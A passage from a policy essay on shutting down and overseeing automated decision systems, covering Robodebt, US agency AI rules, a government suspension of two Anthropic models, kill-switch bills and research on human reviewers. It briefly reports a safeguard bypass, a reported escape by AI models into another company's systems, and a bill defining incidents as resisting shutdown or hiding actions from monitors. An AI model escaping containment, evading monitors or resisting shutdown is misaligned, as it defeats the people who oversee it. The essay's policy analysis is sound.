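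The government also had a fallback ready. Ofqual already had the teachers' grades, so the government could switch to them without reviewing individual cases. Ending Robodebt, by contrast, meant giving up savings that ministers had counted on and, later, paying money back.

The quick reversal caused problems. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose to about 38%, from roughly a quarter in 2019, and popular universities suddenly had to find room for more students. Teachers' estimates may also have had their own biases. The reversal was probably right, because a pupil can do nothing about her school's past results, but it replaced one imperfect method with another. The four-day figure also makes the government look faster than it was, because it had received warnings before any pupil saw a grade and could have acted then.

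### The US rule that unsafe uses must stop

In all three cases, the system ran until somebody forced the government to stop it. The US government has tried to reverse this default for its own agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it, even if nobody has proved that it harmed anyone.

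AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, such as a decision about access to jobs, credit or public services. The agency must test such a system before use, complete an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the operators and provide human oversight. It must also offer people a review or appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public.

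The memorandum has some large exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt. So is software that follows only rules written by people, so the memorandum wouldn't cover an American Robodebt, with its simple division by 26. OMB also states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person refused a benefit by a non-compliant system can't use the memorandum to demand that the agency switch the system off.

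The rule was still in force in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, applied it to federal hiring. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM told agencies that a tool counts as high-impact if officials merely approve its output, but generally not if they independently review the applicant's records and base their decision on that review. The distinction is sensible in principle, but each agency judges its own reviewers, as businesses do under California's privacy rules. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes the guidance as an attempt to expand the use of AI.

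Few agencies reported switching anything off when the April deadline passed, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, which is based on inquiries to 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on safeguards for 90 high-impact uses and had retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, but did not say which. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, although it had retired one high-impact use in a pilot. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had published no update.

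Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, published its update in July. Its changes and those at other agencies show that there are many ways to avoid a shutdown.

| What the agency did | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Retired the tool | Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) retired its "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely immigrants were to abscond |
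| Moved it back to a pilot | ICE reclassified a licence-plate tool in operation since September 2025 and removed the entries on its safeguards |
| Decided that it wasn't high-impact | The Energy Department reclassified two AI assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency a records system |
| Waived a requirement | The Energy Department waived independent review of a document-search tool that it had not even classed as high-impact |
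| Kept using it | The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not met every requirement |

The Hurricane Score is the most important of these retired systems for people subject to consequential decisions. ICE had used it since February 2019 to rate people from one to five while their immigration cases continued. ICE also retired a tool for screening job applicants' CVs that it had introduced only in January. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) gives no official reason for either decision. The deadline may have prompted them, or the tools may not have been useful. The inventory also doesn't indicate whether ICE will revisit decisions that the score influenced.

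Some of the reclassifications were probably correct. A general office assistant isn't usually used to make decisions about people. Homeland Security explained in writing that it downgraded a visa database because staff used it as a search tool, and it moved one airport-screening tool up to high-impact. But the department downgraded another border tool without explanation and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that this might be the most troubling entry.

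A deadline after which systems must stop by default is still better than none. It made agencies publish details that outsiders could question, and a few tools disappeared. But the agency that wants to keep a system decides whether it is high-impact, whether it is a pilot and whether to waive a requirement. Without an independent body to check those decisions, agencies will often find it easier to relabel a tool than to fix or stop it.

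### The order that switched off two AI models

The US government acted much faster against a developer in June 2026. Anthropic released the AI models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export-licence requirement for foreign nationals that led Anthropic to disable both models for everyone.

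The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass some of Fable's safeguards and get it to find software flaws. It feared that foreign military or intelligence services could use the models to attack computer systems. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that this concern had a factual basis in public reports of the models' abilities. But it says a licence requirement covering every foreign person in the world is unprecedented. The Commerce Department had previously advised that giving people remote access to software did not count as an export.

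Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was narrow and that recalling a widely used model over it was disproportionate. The company said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Its later tests found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's AI researchers also judged Fable's safeguards very strong.

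The shutdown lasted 19 days for most users. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned the next day with an added filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

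Organisations that relied on the models had no say in these decisions. Amazon's cloud business, which also sold access to the models, said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes AI tools for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The company said every day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive, according to TechSpot. It dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes, so the court did not rule on whether the order was lawful.

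The order could have done far more damage. Fable had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have built hiring or benefits decisions around it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. If the government had issued the order after a year, deployers might have had thousands of cases waiting and no staff to decide them. According to Mondaq, regulated businesses must now treat such a shutdown as foreseeable, and regulators could penalise those that fail to plan for one.

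The order also shows that governments can stop software within hours when they want to. It was a response to a possible harm to national security. Robodebt had already harmed hundreds of thousands of people, but stopping it would have cost the Australian government money and required it to admit its own mistake.

### Kill-switch laws

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed clearer emergency powers. The American bill, US Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), followed a July 2026 incident in which, TechTarget reports, OpenAI's models escaped a controlled environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The bill has a $500 million revenue threshold and would apply only to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop.

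The Department of Homeland Security could use its emergency power only after a "covered incident", which means that the system has

- resisted a lawful instruction to shut down,
- hidden its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism,
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or
- behaved in an unintended way that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

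A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could also go to a federal appeals court, but its request to the department would not suspend the order. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

Supporters of Rep. Ted Lieu's bill argue that no current law guarantees that developers can stop their most powerful systems. One supporter quoted by Lieu's office says the bill would help American AI advance faster because customers will trust systems that somebody can shut down. Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, expects opposition because building in the capability would be expensive, especially for existing systems. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill in 2026, but it was still at a very early stage in September, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

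In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an emergency. ControlAI, the campaign group that worked on the proposal with him, reports in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that more than ten MPs from different parties support it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, put forward a similar amendment in the House of Lords in September, arguing that the government lacks a clear power to act in an emergency of this kind.

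The government rejected the idea of a kill switch on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. That is true, but it is a better objection to relying on a kill switch alone than to having one, because a shutdown could still protect a British power station from a system running in a British data centre.

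In October the government proposed its own amendment instead. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

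None of these proposals would do much for someone wrongly refused a job or a benefit. Most decision systems are far too small to meet the American bill's thresholds, and even a hiring tool built on one of the largest models would rarely cause a covered incident. For example, a tool that marked down every applicant with a career break would probably be behaving as it was trained to, without causing deaths or resisting instructions.

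Robodebt is an even clearer example. It unlawfully claimed $1.76 billion, many times the bill's damage threshold, but it used very little computing power and worked as the government intended. Kill-switch laws are for systems that escape their operators' control, whereas the people harmed by Robodebt needed protection from the operator.

Supporters could fairly reply that the proposals are meant to prevent catastrophes and shouldn't have to cover benefits or hiring. The proposals might still affect ordinary deployers by accident, because an order to shut down a large model would also disable any hiring or claims tool built on it. The American bill partly addresses this. Developers would have to warn users of an order where practicable, and the department would have to consider requiring developers to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

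The EU AI Act's power to restrict or withdraw high-risk systems is more relevant to people seeking jobs or benefits, because it depends on what a system is for rather than how much computing power went into it. But according to Mondaq, the power is new and it is unclear how regulators would enforce it against a system hosted outside the EU. They could still act against an employer inside the EU if they know it uses the system.

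## What would make these controls work better?

Lawmakers who worry about a decision system usually require a person to oversee it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this often makes things worse. He collected 41 policy documents, from the GDPR to the manuals for American risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green concludes from the research that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. The policies still reassure the public, so agencies can adopt systems they wouldn't be allowed to run unsupervised.

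### Proof before adoption

Policies on meaningful oversight call for reviewers to be free to override the system, to understand it, and to consider all the relevant information. Green doubts that any of this helps much. American judges can already override risk scores, but tend to do so in harmful ways. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check the system's work.

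Green also objects to overrides in principle. If an agency wants them because it doesn't trust the system's accuracy, he thinks it should improve the system or stop using it. If it wants them because the system ignores something important, he thinks it should add the missing factor or stop using the system. He gives the example of a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a score for the risk of reoffending, provided the score didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because he would have received the same one without the score. But a score can only improve sentencing if it changes some sentences.

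Oversight policies can also shift blame onto lower-ranking staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed the investigators, who had been careless but hadn't chosen the software. The chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes an alternative, institutional oversight, that would require an agency to justify a system before adopting it. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, since better accuracy would not justify a use that violates basic rights. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how well independent evidence supports the system.

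| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy system** | People decide, with software only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Trustworthy system** | Software decides, perhaps with light supervision | People decide, with software only where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people and software to work together would have to show by experiment that they can. Green suggests testing this first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who will use the software. The agency would publish the results with its justification for using the system, and an elected body or a public consultation would have to approve it. Monitoring would continue after launch, because officials' habits change.

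Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology, so the approval stage has a precedent. But none of the 41 policies required the experiments, in which an agency tests reviewers together with the system before launch. The proposal as a whole is untested, and Green gives no example of an agency that has completed both stages. Still, it might well have stopped Robodebt, because it would have required the Australian government to publish a legal justification that its own lawyers had already rejected.

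### Why some individual review has to stay

Green accepts that fairness to individuals requires human judgement where a decision depends on ethics or context. This matters more than his argument about overrides suggests, because an agency can't add every missing factor to a model. Some are too rare or too varied. For example, a claimant whose payslips burned in a house fire needs someone who can listen to her, even if the system is right about almost everyone else.

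The research is also more mixed than Green's conclusion. Call screeners in Pennsylvania, for example, noticed faulty risk scores without being warned about them. Review can work when people have the right information and conditions. The better lesson from Green is that an agency may need reviewers, but shouldn't cite them as a reason to trust a system until it has shown that they catch the system's errors.

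That proof is expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that such tests need people trained in experimental methods, and often several studies. Results from one workplace may not hold in another, and an organisation may have to repeat the work when its software or staff changes. The cost per decision would be much higher for a shop that hires ten people a year than for an agency that decides 2,000 claims a day. A developer could test reviewers once for all its customers, though the shop's managers might behave differently from the people in the test.

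Delaying a better system also does harm. If officials get 12% of 2,000 daily decisions wrong and a new system would get 5% wrong, each month of testing (20 working days) would mean 2,800 additional wrong decisions. This is a reason to keep trials short and concentrate them on decisions with severe consequences, but it's a weak reason to skip testing, because without a test the agency wouldn't know that the system was better.

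### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define an effective overseer as someone who meets four conditions:

- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the case and the system to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. The Dutch tax officials who saw a high risk score without any reasons lacked this.
- **Causal power.** Something she can do would really change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work fails this condition, as does a workplace that ignores her objections.
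- **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires her to be alert. A job so dull that anyone's mind would wander fails this condition even if the overseer is conscientious.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk to the people affected. NaviHealth's 1% target gave its case managers a competing aim.

An overseer needs all four, so improving only one may achieve nothing. For example, a Polish job-centre clerk who already thought the profiling was useless would gain little from a course on automation bias if her manager still forbade overrides.

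The definition also affects who can be blamed for a missed error. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has the knowledge, power and self-control to do so. An organisation that gives a reviewer none of these can't fairly hold her responsible when she misses an error. But they drew the conditions partly from philosophical accounts of responsibility and deliberately left open how much of each is enough. An organisation can use the conditions to find a weakness in its oversight, but not to predict how many errors a reviewer will catch.

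Workload and motivation affect whether a reviewer meets the conditions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to oversee an AI grader's marks for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the grader was weak and concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops recorded these impressions but didn't establish which approach catches more errors. Looking only at borderline cases would miss answers that the grader had marked incorrectly but with confidence.

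### Three layers of oversight for one hiring tool

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers because no single reviewer can see every kind of fault. They apply their framework to a tool that scores recorded job interviews. Software transcribes each applicant's answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants rates her fit from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores.

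| Layer | Who oversees | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual case | Hiring manager | Audio quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant herself |
| Whole system | Technician | Accuracy and fairness measures across groups | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether reported problems amount to unfair treatment | Warn the others, stop the scoring and propose a remedy |

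Suppose the software lowers the scores of applicants who speak English as a second language by an average of eight points. The manager may spot one garbled transcript and disregard that score, but she probably won't notice that 60 other applicants are each missing a few points. The technician can find the gap by comparing groups, but he may not know whether it reflects discrimination. The compliance officer is responsible for assessing that.

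Dividing the work creates a new risk, that each overseer may assume another will act. Gaube and colleagues found this risk of diffused responsibility when they filled in their template for the hiring tool, but their example doesn't remove it. The technician and the compliance officer can both stop the scoring, but there is no threshold at which either must do so. The manager, who has to fill posts quickly, can only report a problem. Nobody is assigned to reopen earlier rejections.

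An employer could fix these gaps by naming one person who must stop the tool when the difference between groups passes a set limit, and another who must then contact the affected applicants. The framework would make it easier to see which roles are unfilled. But it has been tested only on paper, in four fields including hiring and air traffic control, so there is no evidence yet that employers who adopt it treat applicants better.

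### What would count as proof

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a list of measures that EU institutions can use to assess their own oversight. The measures go well beyond formally assigning a reviewer.

| What an organisation might claim | What the checklist asks for |
|---|---|
| Reviewers can stop the system | A formal power to halt all of it over a suspected fault, without fear of reprisal |
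| Reviewers have enough time | A maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during review |
| Reviewers notice errors | Measured detection rates, including for planted anomalies |
| Reviewers could manage without the system | Periodic tests of their decisions without its help |
| Severe decisions get extra care | Two people who review independently, records of how often they disagree, and a way to settle disagreements |
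| Somebody checks the reviewers | A record and analysis of every override, plus a regular sample of decisions, such as 10% |
| The organisation learns from failures | An investigation of the underlying causes, and not just of the reviewer's mistake |

A maximum workload might have protected the NaviHealth case manager who had too many patients to process properly. Checking a sample of refusals as well as approvals might have shown how many of Cigna's 1.2-second denials were wrong.

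The checklist also supports part of Green's argument. It advises organisations not to launch a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, because that is a sign of bad design.

But the checklist sets no thresholds. An organisation could set a workload limit of 500 cases a shift, or measure a detection rate of 10%, and still satisfy it. The EDPS calls the checklist a tool for reflection rather than a formal test of compliance, and the checklist contains no evidence that organisations that follow it catch more errors. Measurements can also be used for the wrong purpose, as Cigna's scorecard for its doctors was.

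*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that checklists in general can rest on the assumption that oversight works without ensuring that it does. It suggests using a checklist first, then an experiment if the answers aren't clear enough. For severe decisions, an organisation should probably run the experiment even if every box is ticked, since most boxes concern procedures rather than results.

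Sampling takes staff as well. If the benefits agency rechecked 10% of its 2,000 daily decisions and each reviewer could handle 20 a day, it would need ten reviewers. The agency could sample fewer approvals and more refusals, because refusals do most of the harm to claimants.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The checklist lists override frequency as a possible performance measure. It is easy to collect but isn't very informative by itself. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains why airports need more detailed measures. A bag either contains a prohibited item or doesn't, and the screener either flags it or lets it through, which gives four possible outcomes. An override rate combines two such outcomes, because it counts both the errors a reviewer rightly rejected and the correct decisions she wrongly rejected.

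Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. One reviews carefully, and the other overrides at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overridden, out of 50 | 40 | 3 |
| Correct decisions overridden, out of 950 | 20 | 57 |
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong decisions left after review | 30 | 104 |

A manager who saw only the override rate would think the two reviewers were equally good. If she set a minimum rate to prove that her staff weren't rubber-stamping, she might get more work like the second reviewer's.

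To tell the two apart, an organisation needs cases with known answers. Airports create them by projecting pictures of guns or explosives onto X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening* explains that real threats are so rare that screeners become less inclined to report them and almost never learn whether they would have found one. The planted images make threats appear more often and give screeners regular feedback. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

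Airports have mainly used planted targets to train and monitor staff. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested in four experiments whether they also make screeners better at finding real threats. One experiment examined targets that didn't resemble the planted ones. This matters for deployers because a caseworker who has practised on planted wrong birth dates may not get any better at noticing that a system misjudges people on parental leave.

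*EduPanel* (2026) ran a similar test on experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of errors of two points and 55% of errors of four points. This is more encouraging than the Swiss experiment in which students were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors. The difference may be because the experts knew the subject and had more information than a short profile.

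Overriding every rating the experts disagreed with would have reduced errors only if the system was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. If the system made 50 errors in 1,000 ratings, the experts would have corrected 22 errors and introduced 95 new ones, for a total of 123. Anyone told only that the experts caught 44% of errors would probably have expected an improvement.

The catch rate could be lower in real use, because about a quarter of the AI ratings in the test contained a planted error, and people tend to miss errors more often when they are rare. Another reason for concern is that, after seeing the AI's output, the experts revised their own ratings about as often when it was wrong (21%) as when it was correct (17%).

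To estimate a catch rate of around 44% to within ten percentage points, an organisation needs to plant about 95 errors. If planted errors make up only 5% of cases, so that the work feels normal, the test needs 1,900 cases. A team of 30 caseworkers who each handle 20 cases a day could finish in just over three days, but one caseworker would need 95 days. Airports can assess individual screeners every month because a screener decides on each bag within seconds. A benefits agency can realistically test its team and procedures, but it should be slow to discipline a caseworker for missing three of five planted errors.

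Planted errors also test only for faults that managers have thought of, so a reviewer could pass every test and still overlook a bias that nobody in the organisation suspects. The organisation must make sure that no real person receives a fake refusal, and the EDPS recommends these exercises only where they won't harm anyone or disrupt the reviewers' work. Planting errors is still the most useful item on the checklist, because it measures whether reviewers catch errors rather than whether somebody has told them to.

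### Repairing disclosure laws

An organisation's internal tests don't help outsiders who can't tell whether the law applies to that organisation. New York City's Local Law 144 failed partly for this reason, and researchers have proposed several fixes.

The most important change, proposed by Wright and colleagues, is to define the law's scope by what a tool does. The law would then also cover employers who barely glance at the score. That seems acceptable for a cheap duty such as registration, but less so for an annual audit at a small firm. The EU AI Act takes this approach but doesn't yet apply to hiring, so there is no evidence on how well the approach prevents evasion.

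Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place. Employers would also have to keep old audits available and number each version of a tool, so that researchers could follow its results from year to year. A public archive is cheap and would save time. It wouldn't make a misleading audit more accurate, so they also recommend measuring differences between groups at every possible pass mark and reporting how much the missing data could change the result.

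**Data from suppliers.** Auditors often struggle to get the data they need. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that future laws could let auditors run any test on a system through a controlled connection, without seeing the model's internal values. This would answer much of the trade-secret objection, but it wouldn't provide data that nobody collected, such as the ages missing from the Workday case.

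Developers could also help regulators find the employers that stay silent. Workday told a court that 112 employers had enabled one of the disputed features, a number that no outsider could have worked out from careers pages. A law could require developers to give regulators a confidential list of the employers using their tools. Regulators could then compare the list with the audits they had received instead of waiting for complaints. No city or state discussed here has tried this, and the list would miss tools that employers build themselves.

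Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register a compliant audit before they use a tool, and they want the regulator to monitor compliance and visibly penalise employers for missing audits. Registration works only if the regulator can look for employers that haven't registered, so New York's law should have explicitly allowed the city to inspect on its own initiative. The state Comptroller's audit found potential violations that the city had missed. This suggests that closer inspection uncovers more, but not that employers then treat applicants more fairly.

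Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that their ten recommendations probably wouldn't be enough even if a legislature adopted them all. An audit of one tool can miss discrimination that arises when several tools and a manager act in sequence. Employers might also look for a lenient auditor. Even with a complete archive of honest audits, applicants could still face the same tools unless legislators added a duty to investigate large disparities and correct or justify them.

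### Promising to pay when oversight fails

A customer can't easily check a supplier's claim that trained people are ready to correct its software, because the output can look the same with or without them. In Bauer's model, the supplier makes the claim credible by promising to pay a set sum if its work fails. A supplier with capable reviewers would expect to pay less often, so it could afford a promise that would ruin a supplier without them.

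The supplier has to promise to pay more than the customer loses from a failure, because she can't always prove one happened. If each failure costs her $10,000 and she can prove half of them, she breaks even on average only if the supplier promises $20,000 for each failure she proves ($10,000 ÷ 0.5). She can prove fewer if the reviewers use the same underlying AI model that produced the work, since they may repeat its mistakes. The supplier also needs enough money or insurance to pay, and a court has to be willing to enforce a payment larger than the loss.

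English courts can enforce a promise to pay more than ordinary compensation if it protects a legitimate interest. In Bauer's model, a court will recognise an interest in keeping human reviewers capable only if customers can use such promises to identify good suppliers, and customers can do that only if they expect courts to enforce the promises. The market may therefore settle either on large, credible promises or on ordinary compensation, which doesn't help customers identify good suppliers. If insurers stop covering AI failures for long enough, the market can move to ordinary compensation and stay there after the insurers return.

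This is a theoretical model, and nobody has shown that such promises improve oversight. Bauer chose the figures from legal sources and his own earlier work rather than estimating them from real contracts, and he knows of no court that has recognised the interest the idea depends on. A computer check of part of his mathematics confirms that those conclusions follow from his assumptions, but it does not test whether courts, insurers and customers behave as he assumes. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, since he founded and manages a compliance advisory firm and publishes a book that draws on this work.

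The money would also go to the supplier's customer. If a hiring tool's promised reviewers did not exist, the employer might collect $20,000, but the applicants it wrongly rejected would get nothing unless the contract covered them too.
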